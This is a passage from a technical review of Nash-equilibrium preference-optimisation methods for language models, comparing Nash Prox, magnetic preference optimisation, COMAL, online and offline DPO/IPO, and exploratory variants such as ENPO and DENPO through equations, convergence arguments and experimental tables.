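Nash Prox is the practical version for neural networks. Alongside the current policy and the reference policy, it keeps an anchor π_a that slowly follows the current policy. Write λ = τ + 1/η for the total penalty, and let

w(y) = log π(y) − (τ/λ) log π_ref(y) − (1/(ηλ)) log π_a(y)

The loss, averaged over pairs from the current policy with a stop-gradient on the sampling, is

L_Prox(π) = E[ ( w(y) − w(y') − ( p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 )/λ )² ]

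This is the online IPO loss with a stronger penalty and a geometric mixture of π_ref and π_a as the reference. INPO's loss has almost the same form, but INPO draws its pairs from the policy at the start of the round, which leads to a mirror-descent step. Nash Prox draws them from the policy as it changes, so it approximates a proximal step.

After each update, the anchor's weights move a fraction κ of the way towards the current weights. The schedule κ = 1/(ct + 1) gave the best results. Under this schedule, the anchor after t steps is roughly an average of the last ct versions of the policy. With c = 0.1, it averages about 250 versions after 2,500 steps. The theory instead assumes that the anchor jumps to the current policy after each inner game. In simulations, gradual updates worked better than jumps every 10, 100 or 1,000 steps.

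### Tests on synthetic games

In the main simulation, Tiapkin and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose among 100 responses. Each prompt was a random matrix that determined the preferences, which Bradley–Terry scores could not in general reproduce. The reference policy was uniform, τ was 0.01 and the anchor's penalty was ten times as strong. Over 25 random seeds, Nash Prox reached the smallest gap. Online DPO diverged, and neither online IPO nor EGPO improved steadily.

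The researchers describe this as direct evidence that convergence requires the strong-penalty condition. That claim is too strong, because a gap can rise for a while and still approach zero. In a smaller test on rock-paper-scissors, also with τ = 0.01, the gap sometimes rose under every method, including Nash Prox. EGPO's trial step helped most early in training, and the anchor helped more later. The simulations suggest that the anchor helps in practice, but they do not show that online IPO fails without it.

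### The Gemma-3-4B comparison

The language-model experiment started from Gemma-3-4B, which the researchers first trained to imitate good answers. A preference model built on Gemma-2-2B judged new pairs during one pass through about 80,200 prompts. A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, then compared the final policies. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and discarded the roughly 40% of comparisons in which its choice depended on the order. The table gives the row method's win rate in per cent.

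| | Starting model | Online DPO | Online IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 93.3 | – | 52.8 |
| Online IPO | 93.6 | 47.2 | – |
| Nash Prox | 94.3 | 53.4 | 56.3 |

Tiapkin and colleagues report 99.9% confidence intervals of ±1.7 points for the direct comparisons. Their formula gives about ±3.9 points if each of the 4,220 held-out prompts is counted once and 40% are excluded. Only the win over online IPO would then be statistically significant at that confidence level. Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs.

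The anchor may not explain the whole lead, because the two methods were tuned to different settings. Nash Prox used τ = 0.001 and an anchor penalty of 0.01, while online IPO used τ = 0.01 and a learning rate about three times as high. Their total penalties were similar, but Nash Prox's permanent pull towards the starting model was ten times weaker. Nash Prox also had an extra setting to tune, the anchor's schedule. Online DPO narrowly beat online IPO, the reverse of Calandriello and colleagues' summarisation result, so the ranking of these two losses seems to depend on the task and the tuning.

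Like Nash-MD, EGPO was too slow for this comparison, at an estimated 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. A Nash Prox run took about 11 hours on two GPUs, with a third running the judge. Much of EGPO's time went to the available code repeatedly moving the optimiser's data in and out of GPU memory, so the estimate does not measure how much compute the algorithm itself requires.

### Moving the reference itself

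Magnetic preference optimisation and COMAL also solve a series of regularised games, using the solution of each as the reference for the next. They keep no permanent penalty for moving away from the starting model, so they aim for an equilibrium of the original game, whereas Nash Prox aims for the equilibrium at a chosen τ.

| Method | Penalties in each game | Target | Guarantee for the final policy |
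|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Prox, with exact jumps of the anchor | Towards π_ref and the previous solution | Regularised equilibrium | Converges at a known rate, under the assumptions about the network |
| Magnetic preference optimisation | Towards the previous solution | Original equilibrium | Geometric rate within each game, no rate for the whole series |
| COMAL | Towards the previous solution | Original equilibrium | Converges without a stated rate if some equilibrium has the same support as the starting policy |

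The last two guarantees apply when training can adjust each probability separately. COMAL's support condition is as implausible for text as the full-support assumption behind optimistic multiplicative weights.

In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) use the damped mirror-descent step of Sokota and colleagues within each game. They call the reference a magnet because it attracts the policy. In their theory, they then move the magnet to the equilibrium of that game, which brings it strictly closer to the original game's set of equilibria unless it is already in that set.

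The implementation departs from this theory by using the same frozen copy as both the magnet and the opponent for a set number of steps. If training ran to completion in each interval, it would find the best response to the frozen copy, which is an ordinary mirror-descent step. In the three-response cycle, such steps lead away from the equilibrium. The convergence theorem therefore does not cover the algorithm used in the experiments.

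Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on prompts about safety. With GPT-4o as judge, the trained model beat the starting model in 52%, 70% and 80% of comparisons after one, two and three rounds. Losses fell from 22% to 10%, and the rest were ties. A version trained without self-play on the same number of prompts won only 30% and tied 54%. Moving the reference also worked better than keeping it fixed. This could be because a moving reference lets the policy get further from its starting point, so the result is weak evidence of convergence to the original equilibrium. In a separate run with Llama-3-8B, four rounds raised the average over six general benchmarks only from 33.2 to 34.0.

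Liu and colleagues designed COMAL so that other algorithms can solve the inner games. They prove that KL(π* ‖ π) never rises from one exact solution to the next, for any penalty strength. The proof also covers approximate solutions that make enough progress. In a simulation with cyclic preferences among three responses, COMAL reached the original equilibrium, while INPO settled at the regularised one with a constant gap.

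For language models, Liu and colleagues ran COMAL for 18 rounds, with INPO as the inner solver, and moved the reference every six rounds. They used the same judge for training and evaluation, an equal mixture of two Bradley–Terry models whose combined preferences a single set of scores cannot always reproduce. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, COMAL won 64% of comparisons with INPO and 60% with IPO run in rounds, with each method at its best checkpoint. COMAL's penalties were also fifty times stronger after the sixth round, so this test does not isolate the effect of the moving reference. With Qwen2.5-7B, where all methods kept the same penalty strength, the corresponding win rates were 58% and 57%.

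The advantage was less clear when GPT-4 was the judge. On AlpacaEval, the Llama model trained with COMAL scored 53.5%, compared with 51.6% for INPO and 50.6% for IPO in rounds. On Arena-Hard it scored 41.3%, compared with 43.8% for IPO in rounds. The Qwen model trained with COMAL scored slightly lower than the one trained with IPO in rounds on both benchmarks.

Under the training judge, the Llama model trained with COMAL beat every other trained model directly, but its 90.4% win rate against the starting model was one of the lower ones. Against the same starting model, IPO in rounds won 94.2% of comparisons and ordinary single-pass IPO won 93.0%. Tuning against the starting model alone, as in the Nash Prox experiment, can therefore favour a policy other than the one that does best against strong opponents.

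## What online sampling finds, and what it misses

A training method that converges reliably can still produce a model that gives poor answers if good ones never appear in its data. Drawing pairs from the current policy usually improves the model, but a policy that almost never gives a particular good response is unlikely to learn that the response is good.

### The gap between online and offline training

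Online IPO and online DPO clearly outperformed their offline versions in Calandriello and colleagues' summarisation experiments. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, investigated the cause of such gaps. It studied reward over-optimisation, in which training against an imperfect judge first improves a model and then makes it worse. Online methods had a clear advantage, which neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain alone.

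Offline training made policies better at telling which of two responses people prefer, but worse at writing good responses. Online training had the opposite effect. A policy can rank two responses correctly and still usually write a bad one. For example, suppose the data compare only y₁ and y₂, and the policy gives y₁, y₂ and a bad response y₃ probabilities of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. It correctly ranks y₁ above y₂, but most of the time it writes y₃.

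Importance sampling reweights old pairs to approximate training on fresh data. It multiplies the loss for each pair by π(y)π(y') / (μ(y)μ(y')), where π is the current policy and μ is the distribution that generated the data. With a stop-gradient on these weights, the average IPO update is the same as if both responses had been sampled from π. The method needs no new labels, but it requires the probabilities that μ gave to the responses and cannot account for responses that μ never produced.

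The weights also become very uneven as the policy moves away from μ. A standard rule of thumb is that the old pairs are worth as many fresh pairs as their number divided by the average squared weight, which is at least e^(2 KL(π ‖ μ)). Matching one fresh pair therefore takes at least about seven old pairs at a KL divergence of 1, and at least about 22,000 at a divergence of 5. Importance sampling can correct for small changes in the policy, but after large ones it is usually better to collect new pairs.

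### How better policies produce better data

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain part of the online advantage by tracking coverage during training. In each round of their version of DPO, the current policy generates a batch of pairs, and the next policy minimises the DPO loss on that batch alone. The reference policy stays fixed. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that each response's log-probability changes by a weighted sum of known features.

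Let r be the distance between the current weights and the ideal ones. C(r) is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy within distance r of the ideal weights, where a high coefficient means the policy's samples give little information about the ideal policy. Kim and colleagues prove that, after a batch of n pairs, the squared distance to the ideal weights is at most proportional to C(r)/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. The next policy is therefore closer to the ideal one, so its samples have better coverage and the following batch gives a more accurate estimate.

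The table shows the effect in a simplified calculation that starts from a distance of 5, treats the bound as exact and uses C(r) = e^(2r), the largest value the theory allows. The batch size is just large enough for the first batch to halve the distance. The offline learner gets the same number of labels, but all its pairs come from the starting policy.

| Batches used | Distance, on-policy | Distance, offline |
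|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 1.25 |

The on-policy learner almost reaches the limit set by the batch size after four batches, while the offline learner would need about 21,000 batches to get equally close.

The theorem has the same pattern. Once batches exceed a threshold proportional to the starting coverage coefficient C, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, down to a floor that depends on the batch size. Kim and colleagues also prove that, when scores are bounded, any method that uses only pairs from the starting policy can need at least C/ε² comparisons, up to a constant, to reach an error of ε. On-policy DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε) comparisons, up to further logarithmic factors, where R bounds the starting distance.

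The threshold matters as much as the rate. If the batches in the example were a quarter of the size, the distance would stay at 5 in every round. Both kinds of learner therefore need enough data to make up for the starting policy's poor coverage. The on-policy learner then improves its coverage, while the offline learner's coverage stays the same, so it keeps needing the extra data for every gain in accuracy.

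This also suggests how to divide a labelling budget. Kim and colleagues show that if C(r) grows fast enough, batches can start large, shrink as coverage improves and end with one large batch for precision. With this schedule, the number of rounds does not depend on the target accuracy.

On-policy pairs may not be the best data at the start, when coverage is poor. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to reduce uncertainty about every feature. Two rounds are then enough, and the required number of pairs no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. But finding this distribution requires solving a design problem over the possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for text. They also did not test the method on a language model.

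### Fresh pairs in practice

Kim and colleagues compared on-policy DPO with offline DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a small Pythia model and averaging over five runs. They trained the on-policy version for five rounds and the offline version for five passes through the pairs from the first round. On-policy training gave clearly better summaries, while offline training stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass.

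They repeated the comparison on general instructions with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0. Preference distillation is a variant of DPO that trains on the judge's predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels.

| Method | Offline, 3 passes | On-policy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
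| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 |

The starting model scored 32.0%, so offline DPO achieved about 70% of the on-policy gain. Offline DPO also ended with higher scores on the benchmarks TruthfulQA (57.2 against 55.5) and ARC (65.6 against 64.5).

These comparisons match the number of training passes but not the number of labels. After three rounds, the on-policy model had learned from three times as many judged pairs. Training on the same number of pairs, all drawn from the starting model, would show how much of the gain comes from more data and how much from data drawn from better policies.

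### What remains unproved for cyclic preferences

The coverage argument applies only if the training optimum stays fixed as the data change. DPO's optimum does so under Bradley–Terry preferences, but with cyclic preferences each new batch can move it. In the three-response cycle, if τ is too small, repeated rounds of DPO move the policy away from the equilibrium, even when each round is solved exactly with unlimited labels.

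Kim and colleagues say that their techniques apply to other on-policy methods trained in batches. Extending them to IPO would take a further argument, because IPO's optimum can depend on the sampling distribution even under Bradley–Terry. The theorem for on-policy DPO also does not cover the preference game, where a proof would have to show that the policy approaches the equilibrium and that its data improve along the way.

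### A rare response that decides the game

Online sampling can also fail before the policy moves at all. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this for INPO, which fits each mirror-descent step to pairs from the latest policy. Their example has three responses. Each entry is the probability that the row response beats the column response.

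| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| y₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The reference policy gives y₁ and y₃ a probability of e^(−1/(4τ)) each and gives y₂ the rest. For τ = 0.02, y₁ and y₃ each appear about four times in a million responses. The equilibrium instead gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of about 0.79, 0.03 and 0.18, because y₁ always beats y₂, the reference policy's usual answer.

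INPO starts by drawing pairs from the reference policy. If every pair compares y₂ with itself, the gradient is zero, so the policy doesn't change and the next batch is just as likely to contain only y₂. The duality gap stays at about 0.5 until y₁ or y₃ is sampled.

The proof is mostly counting. A batch of n pairs contains 2n responses, and each is y₁ or y₃ with probability 2e^(−1/(4τ)). The chance of seeing either in a given batch is therefore at most 4n e^(−1/(4τ)). For one of them to be likely to appear, the total number of pairs must reach the order of e^(1/(4τ)).

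| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| e^(1/(4τ)) | 12 | 270,000 |
| Pairs for an even chance of seeing y₁ or y₃ | 2 | 46,500 |

The proof requires τ to be at most about 0.09, so the first column only illustrates the formula. Nan and colleagues summarise the result as a dependence on e^(1/τ), but they prove only a dependence on e^(1/(4τ)). At τ = 0.02, e^(1/τ) is about 5 × 10²¹.

The example uses a different reference policy for each τ, chosen so that y₁ is hard to find but still matters. Lowering τ does not itself make a response rarer. With a weak penalty, the equilibrium can depend on responses that the starting model almost never gives, whereas with a strong penalty, responses this rare would stay rare at the equilibrium and missing them would matter little.

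No response beats y₁, so cyclic preferences are not the cause of the problem. Xie and colleagues had already found the same problem in on-policy DPO under Bradley–Terry. The problem is also consistent with the coverage result, which guarantees fast convergence only when the first batch is large enough to contain useful comparisons.

The bound describes an unfavourable case. Nan and colleagues themselves trained a language model with INPO at τ = 0.0025, where e^(1/(4τ)) is about 10⁴³. Three rounds with 480,000 responses still raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 28.6% to 45.8%. So good answers to ordinary prompts must be much easier to find, or to learn from similar answers, than y₁ is in the example.

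### ENPO: searching for poorly known opponents

Nan and colleagues propose exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), which trains a second policy, the explorer, to produce informative responses. Each round has three steps:

1. An earlier policy and the explorer each supply one response to every new pair. The judge compares the responses in all stored pairs with fresh responses from the latest policy, which gives estimates of their win rates.
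2. The next policy fits the mirror-descent step to these estimates. An extra term rewards it for giving high probability to the latest policy's own samples.
3. The new explorer looks for responses on which the new policy could still disagree strongly with some alternative that the stored pairs have not ruled out.

On average, the extra term in the second step is a KL penalty for moving away from the latest policy. It keeps the update stable, while the explorer handles the search. Xie and colleagues' exploratory version of DPO instead uses its extra term to push the policy away from the reference policy's typical responses.

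In the three-response example, comparisons of y₂ with itself cannot rule out any alternative policy. The alternatives differ most on the rare responses, so the explorer favours a policy that often produces one of them. It can then learn from the judge that y₁ beats y₂ without waiting for the reference policy to produce y₁ by chance.

ENPO's total regret over T rounds is at most proportional to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average policy's duality gap shrinks as 1/√T. The bound has no factor of e^(1/τ), but it includes a measure of how often new responses can provide information that the stored pairs did not, and this measure can be very large for text. The theorem also assumes that the available policies include the required mirror-descent steps, except close to the equilibrium.

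The numerical guarantee is far from practical. For τ = 0.1, even with every other quantity at its smallest allowed value, the bound gives no useful guarantee until about three billion rounds. Round t also requires t²(t + 1) comparisons, which is over a million in round 100. Nan and colleagues aimed to remove the exponential dependence, not to minimise the batch size.

### The practical version on Llama-3-8B

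Direct ENPO (DENPO) replaces the explorer's search with a simpler rule. It labels the response whose log-probability rose more in the latest update as the winner of a pair, then trains the explorer with a DPO loss. If b is the strength of the explorer's penalty, the ideal explorer is

π̂(y) ∝ π_{t−1}(y) ( π_t(y) / π_{t−1}(y) )^(1/b)

For b below 1, this continues the latest change in the policy beyond π_t. It does not look for responses that the data give little information about. In the three-response example that motivates ENPO, INPO's policy never moves, so π_t equals π_{t−1} and the explorer is the same policy. DENPO would therefore get stuck there too.

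The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran for three rounds of 20,000 prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs, with GPT-4 Turbo as the AlpacaEval judge. The starting model scored 28.6% on AlpacaEval and 36.4% on Arena-Hard.

| Step size η | INPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
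| 133 | 45.8 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| 267 | 44.2 | 45.5 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| 533 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 51.4 |
| 1,067 | 26.8 | 47.9 | 17.7 | 55.1 |

DENPO still works at large step sizes that make INPO fail. With each method at its best setting, DENPO's lead shrinks to 2.1 points on AlpacaEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. The standard deviation between runs at these settings was up to about two points. INPO did best at the smallest step size tested, so an even smaller one might have improved its scores further.

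DENPO also used more than twice as many GPU-hours per round. In a single-run comparison at nearly equal compute, INPO trained for six rounds and got much worse towards the end. Its best earlier checkpoints scored 45.2% on AlpacaEval and 51.8% on Arena-Hard, against 46.5% and 54.0% for DENPO.

Nan and colleagues credit DENPO's advantage to both stabilisation and exploration. The results support stabilisation more clearly, since the advantage grows with the step size and no experiment tests the explorer separately. The experiments also do not test cyclic preferences, because the training judge was a score model.

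### Why greedy sampling can still be "efficient"

Wu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about exploration. Their online algorithm, greedy sampling, repeats their offline greedy estimation after every new label. It draws one response in each pair from the latest estimated equilibrium and the other from the reference policy, so it never selects comparisons for their uncertainty.

Greedy sampling has a total regret proportional to log T, which is better than ENPO's √T. As in the offline result, samples from the reference policy eventually cover every possible equilibrium. But this can take exponentially long in 1/τ, which adds an exponential factor to the regret bound.

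Wu and colleagues state the factor as e^(1/τ), but the constants in their detailed proof are much larger. The table compares these constants with the results of Nan and colleagues. It includes Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO), a theoretical variant that also fits a preference function but chooses the second response to make the comparison as uncertain as possible. The first row gives a lower bound on the number of samples, and the other rows give factors in upper bounds on regret. The ENPO and BENPO rows leave out numerical constants.

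| Method | Growth with T | Factor in τ | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, lower bound | – | e^(1/(4τ)) | 12 | 3 × 10⁵ |
| Greedy, Bradley–Terry | log T | (4/τ) e^(2/τ + 1) | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁶ |
| Greedy, any preferences | log T | about (16/τ³) e^(9/τ) | 2 × 10⁴³ | 5 × 10²⁰¹ |
| ENPO | √T | 1/τ² | 100 | 2,500 |
| BENPO | log T | 1/τ | 10 | 50 |

The results are compatible because "efficient" refers to different quantities. Wu and colleagues mean slow growth with the number of rounds at a fixed τ, while Nan and colleagues mean no exponential dependence on 1/τ. The lower bound for INPO is also far below what the greedy guarantee would allow.

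Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs an exponential factor. The three-response example suggests that it does. Suppose the learner has two candidate preference functions, the true one and one in which y₂ always beats both rivals. Until y₁ appears, both fit the labels equally well. If the learner picks the wrong function, that function's equilibrium almost never produces y₁, so the learner can discover the mistake only from the reference policy's samples. At τ = 0.02, discovering it takes about 270,000 rounds on average, and the policy loses about 0.25 against its best opponent in each round.

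In simulations with six possible responses, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than methods that prioritised uncertain comparisons. These tests used τ = 1, and greedy sampling was also run at τ = 1/2 and 1/3. Even at τ = 1/3, e^(1/(4τ)) is only about 2, so the simulations did not cover the range in which rare responses become hard to find.
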